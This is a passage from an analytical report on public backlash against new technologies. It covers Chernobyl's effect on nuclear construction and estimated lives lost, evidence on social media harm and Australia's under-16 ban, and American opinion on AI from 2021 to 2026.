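Fukushima therefore sped up a German backlash that already had a party, a law and 35 years of protest behind it. Britain and France kept their reactors after the accident. Distance from an accident also doesn't reliably predict the reaction. The Kennan Institute observes that the countries closest to Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory, and Ukraine gets more than half its electricity from reactors.

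*The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic, 2020) compared Swedish municipalities that had received different amounts of fallout from Chernobyl. After allowing for earlier views on nuclear power, it found that voters in the more contaminated places were more likely to support the anti-nuclear Greens, who entered parliament in 1988.

#### Chernobyl and reactor building in democracies

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, tried to measure Chernobyl's effect on the whole world. They took the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant and calculated how much the number of working reactors in each one grew per year, before and after the accident:

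effect of Chernobyl = average yearly growth after 1986 − average yearly growth before

Growth fell by 0.30 reactors per country per year. It fell by 0.70 in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985 and did not fall in the others. After adjusting for national income or for each country's long-term trend, Makarin and colleagues found that growth fell in both groups, but at least three times as much in the democracies.

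They suspect that coal, oil and gas interests exploited public fear, which is easier where politicians need donors and votes. Their American data cover 37,203 votes cast by members of Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, members who received more money from fossil-fuel companies were no more hostile to nuclear power than other members. Afterwards, the same members voted against it more often when they received more fossil-fuel money, especially on close votes. In the 1986 election cycle, fossil-fuel companies' donations also rose by about 40 per cent relative to other firms', though that estimate is imprecise.

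In Britain, mining unions sponsored some Labour members of parliament. After Chernobyl, these members gave 0.128 more anti-nuclear speeches a month than otherwise expected, compared with an average of 0.021 for all members. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such increase. The difference appeared only in 1987, as an election approached. This is good evidence that rival industries used the accident in an existing conflict, much as Bishin and colleagues found that existing opponents of gay rights used the Iowa ruling.

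The estimate of how many reactors Chernobyl prevented is much weaker. A reactor takes many years to build, so the number that started up in 1988 mostly reflects orders from the 1970s. An immediate fall can come only from delays to reactors already under construction. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier version of the research, reported such delays. The United States had 90 reactors in 1985 and reached its peak of 111 in 1990, as it finished old orders. Makarin and colleagues extend the pre-Chernobyl trend and conclude that the accident prevented 173 American reactors, but American utilities had ordered none since 1978.

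A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effects of Chernobyl from those of other changes at about the same time. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, for example, and France had less need of new reactors because it already got most of its electricity from them. The division between democracies and other countries is also imprecise. South Korea counts as undemocratic because of its 1985 score, but it became a democracy two years later and kept building reactors.

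#### The estimate of lives lost

To estimate what the missing reactors cost in health, Makarin and colleagues used satellite measurements of particles in the air from 2001 to 2020. When a nuclear plant opened, haze over the nearest city fell by about a fifth in the version they used. They converted this into fine-particle pollution, then into life expectancy, and multiplied by the number of people living nearby. Each plant came out as saving 816,058 life-years, a life-year being one year of life for one person. The worldwide total follows from two multiplications:

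0.301 reactors × 34 countries × 38 years ≈ 389 reactors

389 × 816,058 ≈ 317 million life-years

Makarin and colleagues give the total as 318 million life-years, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain. They warn against taking it literally, because the pollution data start 15 years after the accident and the sum leaves out the risk of further meltdowns. They do not mention that the first line counts reactors, whereas the saving of 816,058 life-years is for a whole plant, and many plants have two or more reactors. This mismatch alone could make the total far too high, apart from the doubts about the figure of 389.

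The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, since a country that forgoes a reactor usually burns more fossil fuel. Germany is a simpler test because it closed existing reactors. Makarin and colleagues cite Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), who found that the closures after Fukushima increased air pollution and cost German society three to eight billion euros a year.

### Safer reactors or fewer reactors?

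Some opponents wanted safer reactors and others wanted none, but the same rule could satisfy both. A 1976 California law barred new nuclear plants until, among other conditions, the nuclear waste problem was solved. This requirement was reasonable, but the United States still had no permanent disposal site decades later, so the safety condition worked as a ban.

Reactors became safer. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces American safety culture to protesters at plants such as Seabrook, who learned enough engineering and law to find specific faults. The accidents themselves probably did more than the protesters to improve safety. After Chernobyl, engineers modified the remaining reactors of the same type, and GZERO Media (2026) describes how other countries tightened their standards and installed faster shutdown systems.

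But the slowdown also kept old reactors running. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by 3.75 years relative to reactors elsewhere. Using records of past incidents, they predict that older reactors and earlier designs are riskier. Engineers expect the newest designs to suffer core damage at most 60 times in 100 million years of operation, compared with about 1,000 times for the older generation. These risk estimates are predictions, and cost might have kept utilities from replacing their old reactors anyway. Still, opponents who blocked a new reactor did not necessarily reduce the danger if an old one stayed open in its place.

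Collingridge's account fits this outcome quite well. Governments applied the strictest rules to plants not yet built, because existing ones were expensive to replace.

### Support returns

American support for nuclear power has fallen and recovered. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025) reports that 62 per cent were in favour in 2010 and 61 per cent in 2025. In 2016, a majority was opposed for the only time since the series began in 1994. Makarin and colleagues attribute that year's low of 44 per cent to Fukushima, but supporters still outnumbered opponents in 2015, four years after the accident. Gallup's suggestion that cheap petrol had made people less concerned about energy fits the timing better.

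Support for nuclear power has recovered in both parties. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports that 59 per cent support building more plants, up from 43 per cent in 2020. Support rose by 16 points among Republicans, to 69 per cent, and by 15 among Democrats, to 52 per cent. Supporters most often mentioned clean or low-carbon power, while opponents still mentioned safety. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) finds that worries about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018, and that cost remains a main concern.

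People are warier of a nuclear plant near their own home. In March 2026, Gallup (2026) found 53 per cent opposed to one in their area, down from 63 per cent in 2005. Opposition to a local AI data centre is much higher, at seven in ten, according to Gallup's *Energy* page.

Governments have also become more supportive of nuclear power. President Trump issued four executive orders in 2025 to expand it, and a tax law that July kept many nuclear subsidies. The same year, Belgium's parliament repealed its plan to abandon nuclear power. Technology companies that need electricity for data centres have become interested in reopening closed plants, including the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which shut in 2019 when gas was cheap.

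Construction has recovered much less than public opinion. The United States had 94 reactors in 2025, having opened three and closed eight over the previous decade. The estimated cost of two new reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion during construction. If public opposition was the main obstacle, construction should pick up as opposition fades, but reactors take so long to build that it is too early to tell. The earlier slowdown also left behind rules and a loss of expertise that may outlast the opposition.

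The owners of Sweden's Barsebäck plant closed its two reactors in 1999 and 2005, after years of complaints from Copenhagen, just across the water. nuclear-news' *Poll shows many Danes worried about planned nuclear reactors at Barsebäck* (2026) reports that another company applied in June 2026 for state aid to build two new reactors there. About 38 per cent of Danes thought they should not be built, but the more immediate obstacle was that the site's owner did not intend to provide the land.

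## Smartphones, social media and laws restricting children's use

Unlike nuclear reactors, smartphones and social media reached the public without a licensing process in which opponents could object. Facebook, which started as a network for university students, opened to anyone aged 13 or over in September 2006, and Apple began selling the iPhone in June 2007. By 2011 half of American adults used social media, and by early 2015 about three quarters of American teenagers had a smartphone or access to one.

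Early commentary on social media was mostly enthusiastic. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, protesters organised on Facebook and Twitter, and many journalists described it as a force for democracy. That view became harder to hold in March 2018, when newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on Facebook users without their consent. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

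### When opinion turned

Pew Research Center's *Americans much less positive about tech companies' impact on U.S.* reports that the share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71 per cent in 2015 to 50 per cent in 2019. Negative views rose from 17 to 33 per cent. Gallup/Knight Foundation's *Techlash?* reports that positive views of the internet industry fell from 60 to 43 per cent over the same years.

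These figures show that opinion fell between 2015 and 2019, but they cannot show whether Cambridge Analytica caused the fall. Russia's use of Facebook during the 2016 election was another likely reason. Some of the fall may have had little to do with technology, since the Mercatus Center's *Amidst "Techlash," Many Americans Still View Technology Industry in a Positive Light* notes that opinion of churches, colleges and the media had worsened too.

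Pew Research Center found that positive views of technology companies fell by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans between 2015 and 2019, to 54 per cent and 44 per cent respectively. According to MediaPost's *Pew Finds Republicans And Democrats Agree On Something*, 64 per cent of Americans think social media has a mostly negative effect on the country, the same share as in 2020, and 10 per cent think the effect is mostly positive.

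People are much less negative about their own use. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), only 30 per cent of Americans said social media had a negative effect on their own life, while 35 per cent said it had a positive one. Many people therefore seem to worry about its effect on others, and children are the most likely group.

In 2017 some American parents started Wait Until 8th, a pledge not to give children a smartphone until they are about 13 or 14. The following year, former technology workers founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigned against addictive design. In Australia, a national campaign for a minimum age began only in 2024.

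A reasonable date for the wide adoption of smartphones and social media is 2012. Half of American adults were already using social media by then, and half of teenagers had smartphones a year or two after adults reached that level. Australians took up both at about the same time as Americans.

| | Organised opposition | First binding restriction | Opposition lag | Policy lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
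| United States | About 2018 | 2023, Florida's law on phones in schools | About 6 years | About 5 years |
| Australia | 2024 | 2025, minimum age of 16 for accounts | About 12 years | About 1 year |

The two countries took almost the same time, 11 and 13 years, to go from wide adoption to restriction. They differ mainly in when the opposition counts as organised, which is partly a matter of judgement. The dates also depend on what people were trying to restrict. For example, the Australian state of Victoria banned phones in its state schools in 2020, well before anyone campaigned nationally for a minimum age.

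### How much harm does social media do?

The psychologist Jean Twenge showed in *iGen* (2017) that American teenagers' mental health had worsened from about 2012, just as smartphones became common. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, made a fuller case for a link between the two in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). In the American survey he uses, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had major depression in the past year rose from about 12 per cent in 2010 to about 29 per cent in 2021.

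Haidt argues that phones took time away from sleep and from friends, broke up children's attention and were designed to be hard to put down. Girls suffered most, partly because they constantly compared themselves with others. Several other English-speaking countries saw similar rises, which counts against purely American causes. Haidt also cites a British study in which girls who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about three times as likely to be depressed as girls who spent none.

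Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski had already questioned this sort of evidence in 2019. They analysed surveys of 355,358 American and British teenagers in thousands of ways, varying how they measured wellbeing and which background factors they accounted for. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in wellbeing, and its association with wellbeing was about as strong as that of regularly eating potatoes.

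Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues replied in 2022 that this figure mixed social media with television and computers, and girls with boys. When they looked only at girls and social media, they found a correlation with poor mental health of about 0.2. Researchers square a correlation to get the share of variation it explains:

0.06² ≈ 0.4%  and  0.2² = 4%

These two small percentages are a poor guide to what the correlations mean in practice. Suppose half of all girls are heavy users. With a correlation of 0.06, 53 per cent of heavy users and 47 per cent of light users would have more symptoms of depression than the median girl. With a correlation of 0.2, the figures would be 60 and 40 per cent, a gap that most parents would care about.

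However, a correlation doesn't show that social media causes depression. The psychologist Candice Odgers, who reviewed Haidt's book in *Nature*, argued that studies had found no effects, small effects or mixed results. Odgers added that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more, or differently, and pointed to other possible causes, including the 2008 financial crisis. Haidt replied that the American economy was recovering while teenagers' mental health got worse.

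Two studies come closer to measuring cause and effect. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. They found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived. In an experiment, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and those adults felt better by about 0.09 standard deviations.

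These effects seem real but too small to explain the rise in depression on their own. If symptoms follow a bell curve and 12 per cent of girls are past the threshold for depression, worsening everyone's symptoms by 0.085 standard deviations would raise that share to about 14 per cent. Raising it to 29 per cent would take a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations, seven times as large. Haidt can fairly object that the Facebook of 2005 had no smartphone app or endless video, and that its users were students rather than 12-year-olds, but those differences would have to account for a large gap.

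The effects of social media probably depend on age. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) followed Australian adolescents from age 12 to 18. Those who used social media for more than two hours a day had a higher risk of serious depressive symptoms a year later, and the added risk was greatest at 12 and 13. The content children see may matter as much as their screen time. *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media* (Lim, Cheng and Lim, 2026) reviews the research and rejects a simple screen-time model in favour of one that includes harmful content and how vulnerable the child already is.

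Social media probably harms some young people, especially younger girls who use it heavily, but its average effect is small. No one has proven that it caused most of the rise in teenage depression.

### Phones in schools

Haidt proposed keeping phones out of schools, and governments found this the easiest of his book's ideas to adopt. Many had begun doing so before the book appeared. France banned pupils up to about 15 from using phones at school in 2018, and in 2023 Florida passed the first state law of the recent American wave, restricting phone use during lessons. By the end of 2025, more than 30 American states had laws or policies on phones in schools.

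School phone bans have had modest results. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English secondary schools and found no difference in mental wellbeing between schools that restricted phones and schools that allowed them. Pupils at the stricter schools used their phones less during the school day, but not clearly less overall. David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) found that in a large Florida school district, suspensions rose in the first year of a ban as teachers enforced it, and test scores improved slightly in the second.

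### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has gone further by requiring ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Children can still see whatever a platform shows without a login.

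By mid-December the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. This figure is a poor measure of how many children left, because Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many must have had several accounts or abandoned old ones.

*Early days, early insights* (2026), a survey by the government's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, compares the answers that 803 children aged 10 to 15 gave just before the law took effect with their answers about three months later.

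| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Child had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child agreed that "most kids my age use social media" | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parent did not know that the child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |
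| Parent supported the age limit | 68.6% | 68.1% |

About a fifth of the children with accounts had lost them, but most children kept using the platforms, and few needed a clever workaround. Half of those who still had an account said one reason was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 per cent said one reason was that it had guessed their age wrongly. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, had already complained about this in *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), which described platforms letting children repeat the same age check until they passed.

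The survey found little change in wellbeing, and 65 per cent of the children thought the law had not affected them. The survey had no comparison group, so the small changes are hard to interpret. Children normally use social media more as they get older, so the law may have reduced use by slightly more than the table shows. The rise in parents who did not know about their child's use may be a harmful effect of the law, since a child who is not supposed to have an account has a reason to hide it.

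For *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) surveyed 408 adolescents and compared those just under 16, whom the law covers, with those just over, whom it does not. They found no sudden difference in use between the two groups, and more than 85 per cent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms.

This study is too small to show that the ban failed, although newspapers reported it as evidence of failure and Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association* quotes a cybersecurity professor who called a simple ban "ineffective". Barnes and colleagues had aimed for 450 participants, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use. They could easily have missed a fall of 10 or even 20 points. Some participants who were just over 16 at the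 follow-up had been 15 when the law began, so they might also have lost accounts, which would have hidden part of any effect.

On simple averages, daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16. With so few participants, this could be chance, and BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, adds that most of them lived in one state. More importantly, an editorial published with the study says that platforms have hardly enforced the rule. Until they do, Australia's experience can't show whether keeping children off social media improves their mental health.

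The government has responded by trying to force compliance. The eSafety Commissioner's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* explains that the regulator had not fined anyone because it must first prove systematic failures in court. In June 2026 the government announced that it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million, as AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reports. Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026) reports that in October the government was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) describes two constitutional challenges to the law heard in November, one from a rights group and one from Reddit, both based partly on freedom of political communication.

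### Countries and states that followed

Other governments acted before seeing the results of Australia's law. In April 2026, when that law had been in force for four months, OECD's *The push for social media age restrictions is spreading fast* (2026) counted 25 countries with a law or a proposal, though only three of the laws were in force. By September, seven countries had measures in place or due to start, according to *Countries move to ban social media for children* (Ayobami, 2026).

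The table lists the main laws. Most of the dates come from *Countries considering social media delays* by the Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell age checks and so has an interest in the spread of these laws.

| Country | Minimum age | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 16 | December 2025 |
| Brazil | None, but under-16s must link accounts to a guardian's | March 2026 |
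| Indonesia | 16 | By April 2026 |
| Malaysia | 16 | June 2026 |
| Turkey | 15 | November 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 16 | Planned for spring 2027 |
| United Arab Emirates | 15 | Planned for June 2027 |

Counts of countries that ban children from social media vary because the laws differ. Brazil appears on most lists of bans, but CEPA, an American think tank, points out that its law sets no minimum age. Canada's bill, introduced in June 2026, would let under-16s use platforms that meet safety criteria, which would give companies a reason to change their products as well as their age checks.

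American states have had less success. In March 2023, Utah passed the first law requiring parental consent for minors' social media accounts, and in 2024 Florida voted to ban accounts for children under 14. Industry groups challenged these and similar laws on free speech grounds, and judges blocked several. The same policy can therefore become binding within a year in one country and be tied up in court for years in another, even if public support is equally strong.

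### Why legislators acted before the science was settled

Legislators had to decide whether social media was safe enough for children, which was an easier question than the one researchers were asking, whether it had caused an epidemic of depression. In 2023 the US Surgeon General concluded that there was not enough evidence to say social media was safe enough for children. That put the burden of proof on the companies, and a small or uncertain effect was no longer a reason to do nothing.

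Depression was only one of the worries, and parents had others that didn't depend on a statistical correlation. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, cites a study for the Australian government in which 96 per cent of children aged 10 to 15 used social media. About 70 per cent of them had seen harmful content, more than half had experienced cyberbullying and about 14 per cent had experienced grooming behaviour.

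There is a good argument for a law even when people use social media by choice. A child without an account misses out if everyone else has one, so parents individually give in to something most would prefer to refuse together. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this problem among American college students. On average, students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for a month on their own, but would have paid about $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to leave. Fewer Australian parents now feel pressure to conform, which is an early sign that even a badly enforced law can make it easier for parents to refuse.

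Australia's minimum-age law for social media passed quickly because of domestic politics. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, started work on a state law in 2024 after his wife read *The Anxious Generation* and told him to do something about it. News Corp, whose papers were in a dispute with Meta over payments for news, ran a national campaign for a minimum age. The federal opposition promised a minimum age in June, and the Labor government announced its own plan in September, with an election due within months. Parliament passed the bill that November, just over a week after it was introduced, and gave the public about one day to comment. More than 140 academics and child-welfare experts had signed a letter against it.

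The order of events fits Collingridge's account of effects that come to light late, but years of worry alone had not produced a minimum age. Leaders and newspapers turned that worry into a law, much as Bishin and colleagues would expect. Unlike the organisers in Iowa, they had the support of the majority. The law also put little burden on the government and fell mainly on foreign companies and on children, who cannot vote.

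### Why protecting children united the parties

American politicians in both parties disliked the big platforms. Many Republicans thought the platforms removed too much conservative speech, while many Democrats thought they left up too much falsehood and abuse. Any rule about what platforms should remove would therefore have pleased one party and alarmed the other.

Competition and privacy were less partisan issues, but lawmakers disagreed over the details. In 2022 a Senate committee voted 16 to 6 for a bill to stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products, and a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a national privacy law. Neither bill reached a final vote. The competition bill faced heavy industry lobbying, and Californian Democrats opposed the privacy bill because it would have preempted, or overridden, their state's stronger law.

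Protecting children appealed to both parties because conservatives already wanted to defend parents' authority and liberals already wanted to regulate large companies. Republican-led Utah and Florida restricted minors' accounts, while Democratic-led New York and California restricted the addictive feeds that platforms show to minors. Sara Watson, a technology analyst, calls youth protection "the easiest bipartisan pathway" in Harvard Gazette's *You take AI, I'll take my iPod (if I can find it)*.

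Public support for restrictions has grown since the first laws. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 78 per cent of Americans want social media companies to check users' ages, up from 71 per cent in 2023, and 85 per cent want parental consent for minors' accounts, up from 81. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* reports that nearly six in ten backed a ban, with support in both parties.

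This agreement is weaker when a bill affects speech. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have made platforms responsible for preventing certain harms to minors. The House never voted on it, partly because some members feared that companies would hide lawful material to protect themselves.

### Has distrust of social media carried over to AI?

Several observers think that people are judging AI by their experience of social media. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily says that many Americans do not expect to be among the winners from AI, based on the past 20 years of technology. The idea is plausible, especially since Meta and Google are prominent in both industries. Opinion of technology companies had also fallen well before ChatGPT appeared, so existing distrust could carry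 over to AI.

There is much less survey evidence. In early 2026, YouGov found that Americans rated the effects of AI and social media on their own lives similarly.

| Effect on own life | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | 72% | 8% |
| Smartphones | 65% | 13% |
| Social media | 35% | 30% |
| AI | 30% | 26% |

The similarity is consistent with distrust of social media carrying over to AI, but these averages cannot show whether the same people dislike both. They show that Americans distinguish between technologies, since most are still happy with the internet and their phones. A better test would follow the same people from before ChatGPT's release and check whether those who already distrusted social media later became more hostile to AI, controlling for their general trust in institutions.

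People also have complaints about AI that do not depend on Facebook's record. Watson says they resent companies adding AI to their phones and software without asking, and mentions worries about work, particularly for new graduates. Campaigners and legislators can draw more directly on the fight over social media, reusing methods such as age checks and parental consent in rules for chatbots.

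## Public opinion on AI from 2021 to 2026

Americans took years to turn against social media, but they were wary of AI before most of them had used a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports six years of answers on whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

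| Year | All adults | 18 to 29 | 30 to 49 | 50 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The pollsters recruit a standing panel by drawing home addresses at random, and weight the answers to match the adult population. The latest survey, in June 2026, had 3,488 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about two points for the national figure and perhaps five for a single age group. The changes in the national figure since 2023 are small enough to be due to chance, but the earlier rise from 38 to 52 per cent was too large for chance to explain.

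In 2026, 37 per cent of Americans were equally concerned and excited about AI, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The survey question measures the balance of these feelings, not their strength, so people who are more concerned than excited do not necessarily oppose AI or want less of it.

National concern about AI has hardly changed since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Young adults were the least worried group in 2021 and are now more worried than people aged 50 to 64. From 2021 to 2026, the share of young adults who were more excited than concerned fell from 25 to 11 per cent. Under Norris and Inglehart's theory, older people should react most strongly, so the theory does not explain the recent rise in concern among young adults.

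Worry about jobs has grown too. In 2026, 71 per cent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Only 5 per cent expected more jobs. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent among adults under 30 and from 58 to 63 per cent among those over 65.

### Was the reaction delayed?

Most of the national rise in concern about AI came within a few months of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. In the 2022 survey, conducted about two weeks after the release, 38 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited. By the following summer, 52 per cent were.

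Few Americans were regular users at that point. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports that 49 per cent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from about a third in 2024. If a technology is widely adopted once between a third and a half of people use it, chatbots became widely adopted between 2024 and 2026, one to three years after concern about AI reached its present level.

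So public opinion did not react late. These figures remove one reason to expect a long opposition lag, though they don't show when any organised opposition began. Opponents of AI have had a wary public to recruit from almost since ChatGPT appeared, whereas campaigners against social media had to wait for opinion to turn negative.

Young adults' concern rose later, by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, as more of them came to expect job losses. The rise may be a response to using AI or to bad news about jobs for new graduates, although two trends can rise together without one causing the other. It is not yet good evidence for Ogburn's account of accumulating harm, because the jobs question is about the next 20 years, not losses that have already happened.

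Using AI has not made people trust it. Pew Research Center notes that adults under 30 are the age group most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for themselves, even though most of them use chatbots. In the February 2026 survey, 40 per cent of all adults thought AI would make society worse, and about two thirds thought it was advancing too quickly. Social media is also heavily used but poorly regarded, so widespread chatbot use is weak evidence that people will oppose restrictions on AI.

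### Republicans and Democrats change places

Republicans were at first more worried about AI than Democrats, by about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023 (Tech Brew, 2025). By June 2025 the gap had disappeared. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI.

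Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned in 2025, but they had reached the same figure by moving in opposite directions. Democrats' concern had risen from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023 and was still rising, while Republicans' concern had fallen by 9 points since 2023. If those trends continued, the parties would be level only briefly before Democrats became the more concerned. Several other polls also found the parties in agreement about the dangers of AI or the need to regulate it.

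Republicans and Democrats already disagreed about whom to trust to regulate AI. In a separate survey in March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it effectively, while 33 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union. Large majorities of both parties distrusted China.

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares answers from before and after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The table shows the percentage who had little or no confidence in the government or in companies. (The wording differs from the March 2025 question, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.)

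| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 |
| | 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| | 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 |

Confidence in government changed because voters trust a government more when their own party runs it. Answers to a question about food safety would probably change in much the same way.

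The change in confidence in companies is more significant, because the election did not change who controlled them. Views of them polarised, with the gap between the parties growing from 1 point to 12 while overall distrust stayed at 59 per cent. Trump's promotion of the American AI industry may have given his supporters and opponents a cue about which side to take, but the figures alone can't show that.

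In July 2026, Pew Research Center found that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. A party that took a clear position could still attract many of these people, or could lead its opponents' supporters to take the opposite position.

### Opinion in other countries

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) compares the United States with 24 other countries and reports that Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of them.

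Support for regulating AI is much more widespread. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. On average, respondents in each country agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose governments have taken very different approaches to regulation.

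Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals' features varied at random so that the researchers could measure how much each feature affected the choice. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either government or technology firms in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally.

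Respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, choosing safety proposals roughly 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals 44 per cent. This gap was about four times as large as the gaps on the other two features. It was widest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and in China it was small enough that it could be due to chance. Left-right ideology did not predict either support for regulation or the preference for safety.

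This preference is consistent but moderate, and respondents did not have to weigh it against higher prices, slower growth or lost jobs, because the proposals did not mention them. Even the less popular proposals scored above the midpoint when respondents rated each one separately, which suggests that many would accept almost any regulation of AI. A politician who wanted to weaken safety rules could propose some other kind of regulation without offending most of these respondents.

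Richer, better-educated people in senior jobs put less weight on safety than everyone else. Experts and the public differ more sharply in the United States. The Next Web cites a 2024 survey in which 56 per cent of AI experts but 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Officials who rely on the experts' view could misjudge the public, as Klarman thinks the Supreme Court did in Roe v. Wade.

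### How much AI mattered to voters in 2026

In polls before the congressional elections of November 2026, Americans were much more likely to pick AI as an issue that mattered to them when it was on a list than when they had to think of an issue themselves.

| Date | Question | Leading issues | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | The one issue voters most wanted candidates to discuss, in their own words | Economy, 29% | Under 4% |
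| 8 to 12 October | Issues among the most important to their vote | Economy, 85%; cost of living, 84% | 35% |
| 1 to 19 October | Issues extremely important to their vote for Congress | Economy, healthcare and Iran (Iran, 47%) | Data-centre construction, 30% |

The July figures come from Pew Research Center, which listed every answer that at least 4 per cent of registered voters gave. AI was not on the list. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the first October poll, by AP-NORC, and the AI and Iran figures from the second, by Gallup. The order of the leading issues in Gallup's poll comes from *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

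Respondents to the October polls could call any number of issues important, so the 35 per cent for AI includes many people who cared more about several other issues. Healthcare and the war with Iran scored almost twice as high. The July question allowed only one answer, so an issue that everyone ranked fifth would score zero. Together, the polls suggest that around a third of voters took AI into account, but that it was the main issue for very few of them.

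Congressional staff had much the same impression. Punchbowl News surveyed senior staff in April 2026 for *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Only 6 per cent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93 per cent named inflation and the cost of living. Democratic and Republican staff hardly differed on AI.

Voters had opinions about AI even though the issue had low salience. EconoTimes also reports a Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026, in which 91 per cent of adults considered guardrails on AI important and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Principles often attract such broad support before anyone has had to accept the trade-offs or turn them into law. Most Americans also supported the Equal Rights Amendment, but an organised minority defeated it.

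Local data centre construction may be the exception. In *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) asked 3,917 registered voters about elected officials who support building data centres in their area. They found that 61 per cent disliked such officials and 8 per cent liked them. Dislike was much more common among Democratic voters (75 per cent) than Republican voters (44 per cent), but more Republican voters disliked such officials than liked them (14 per cent).

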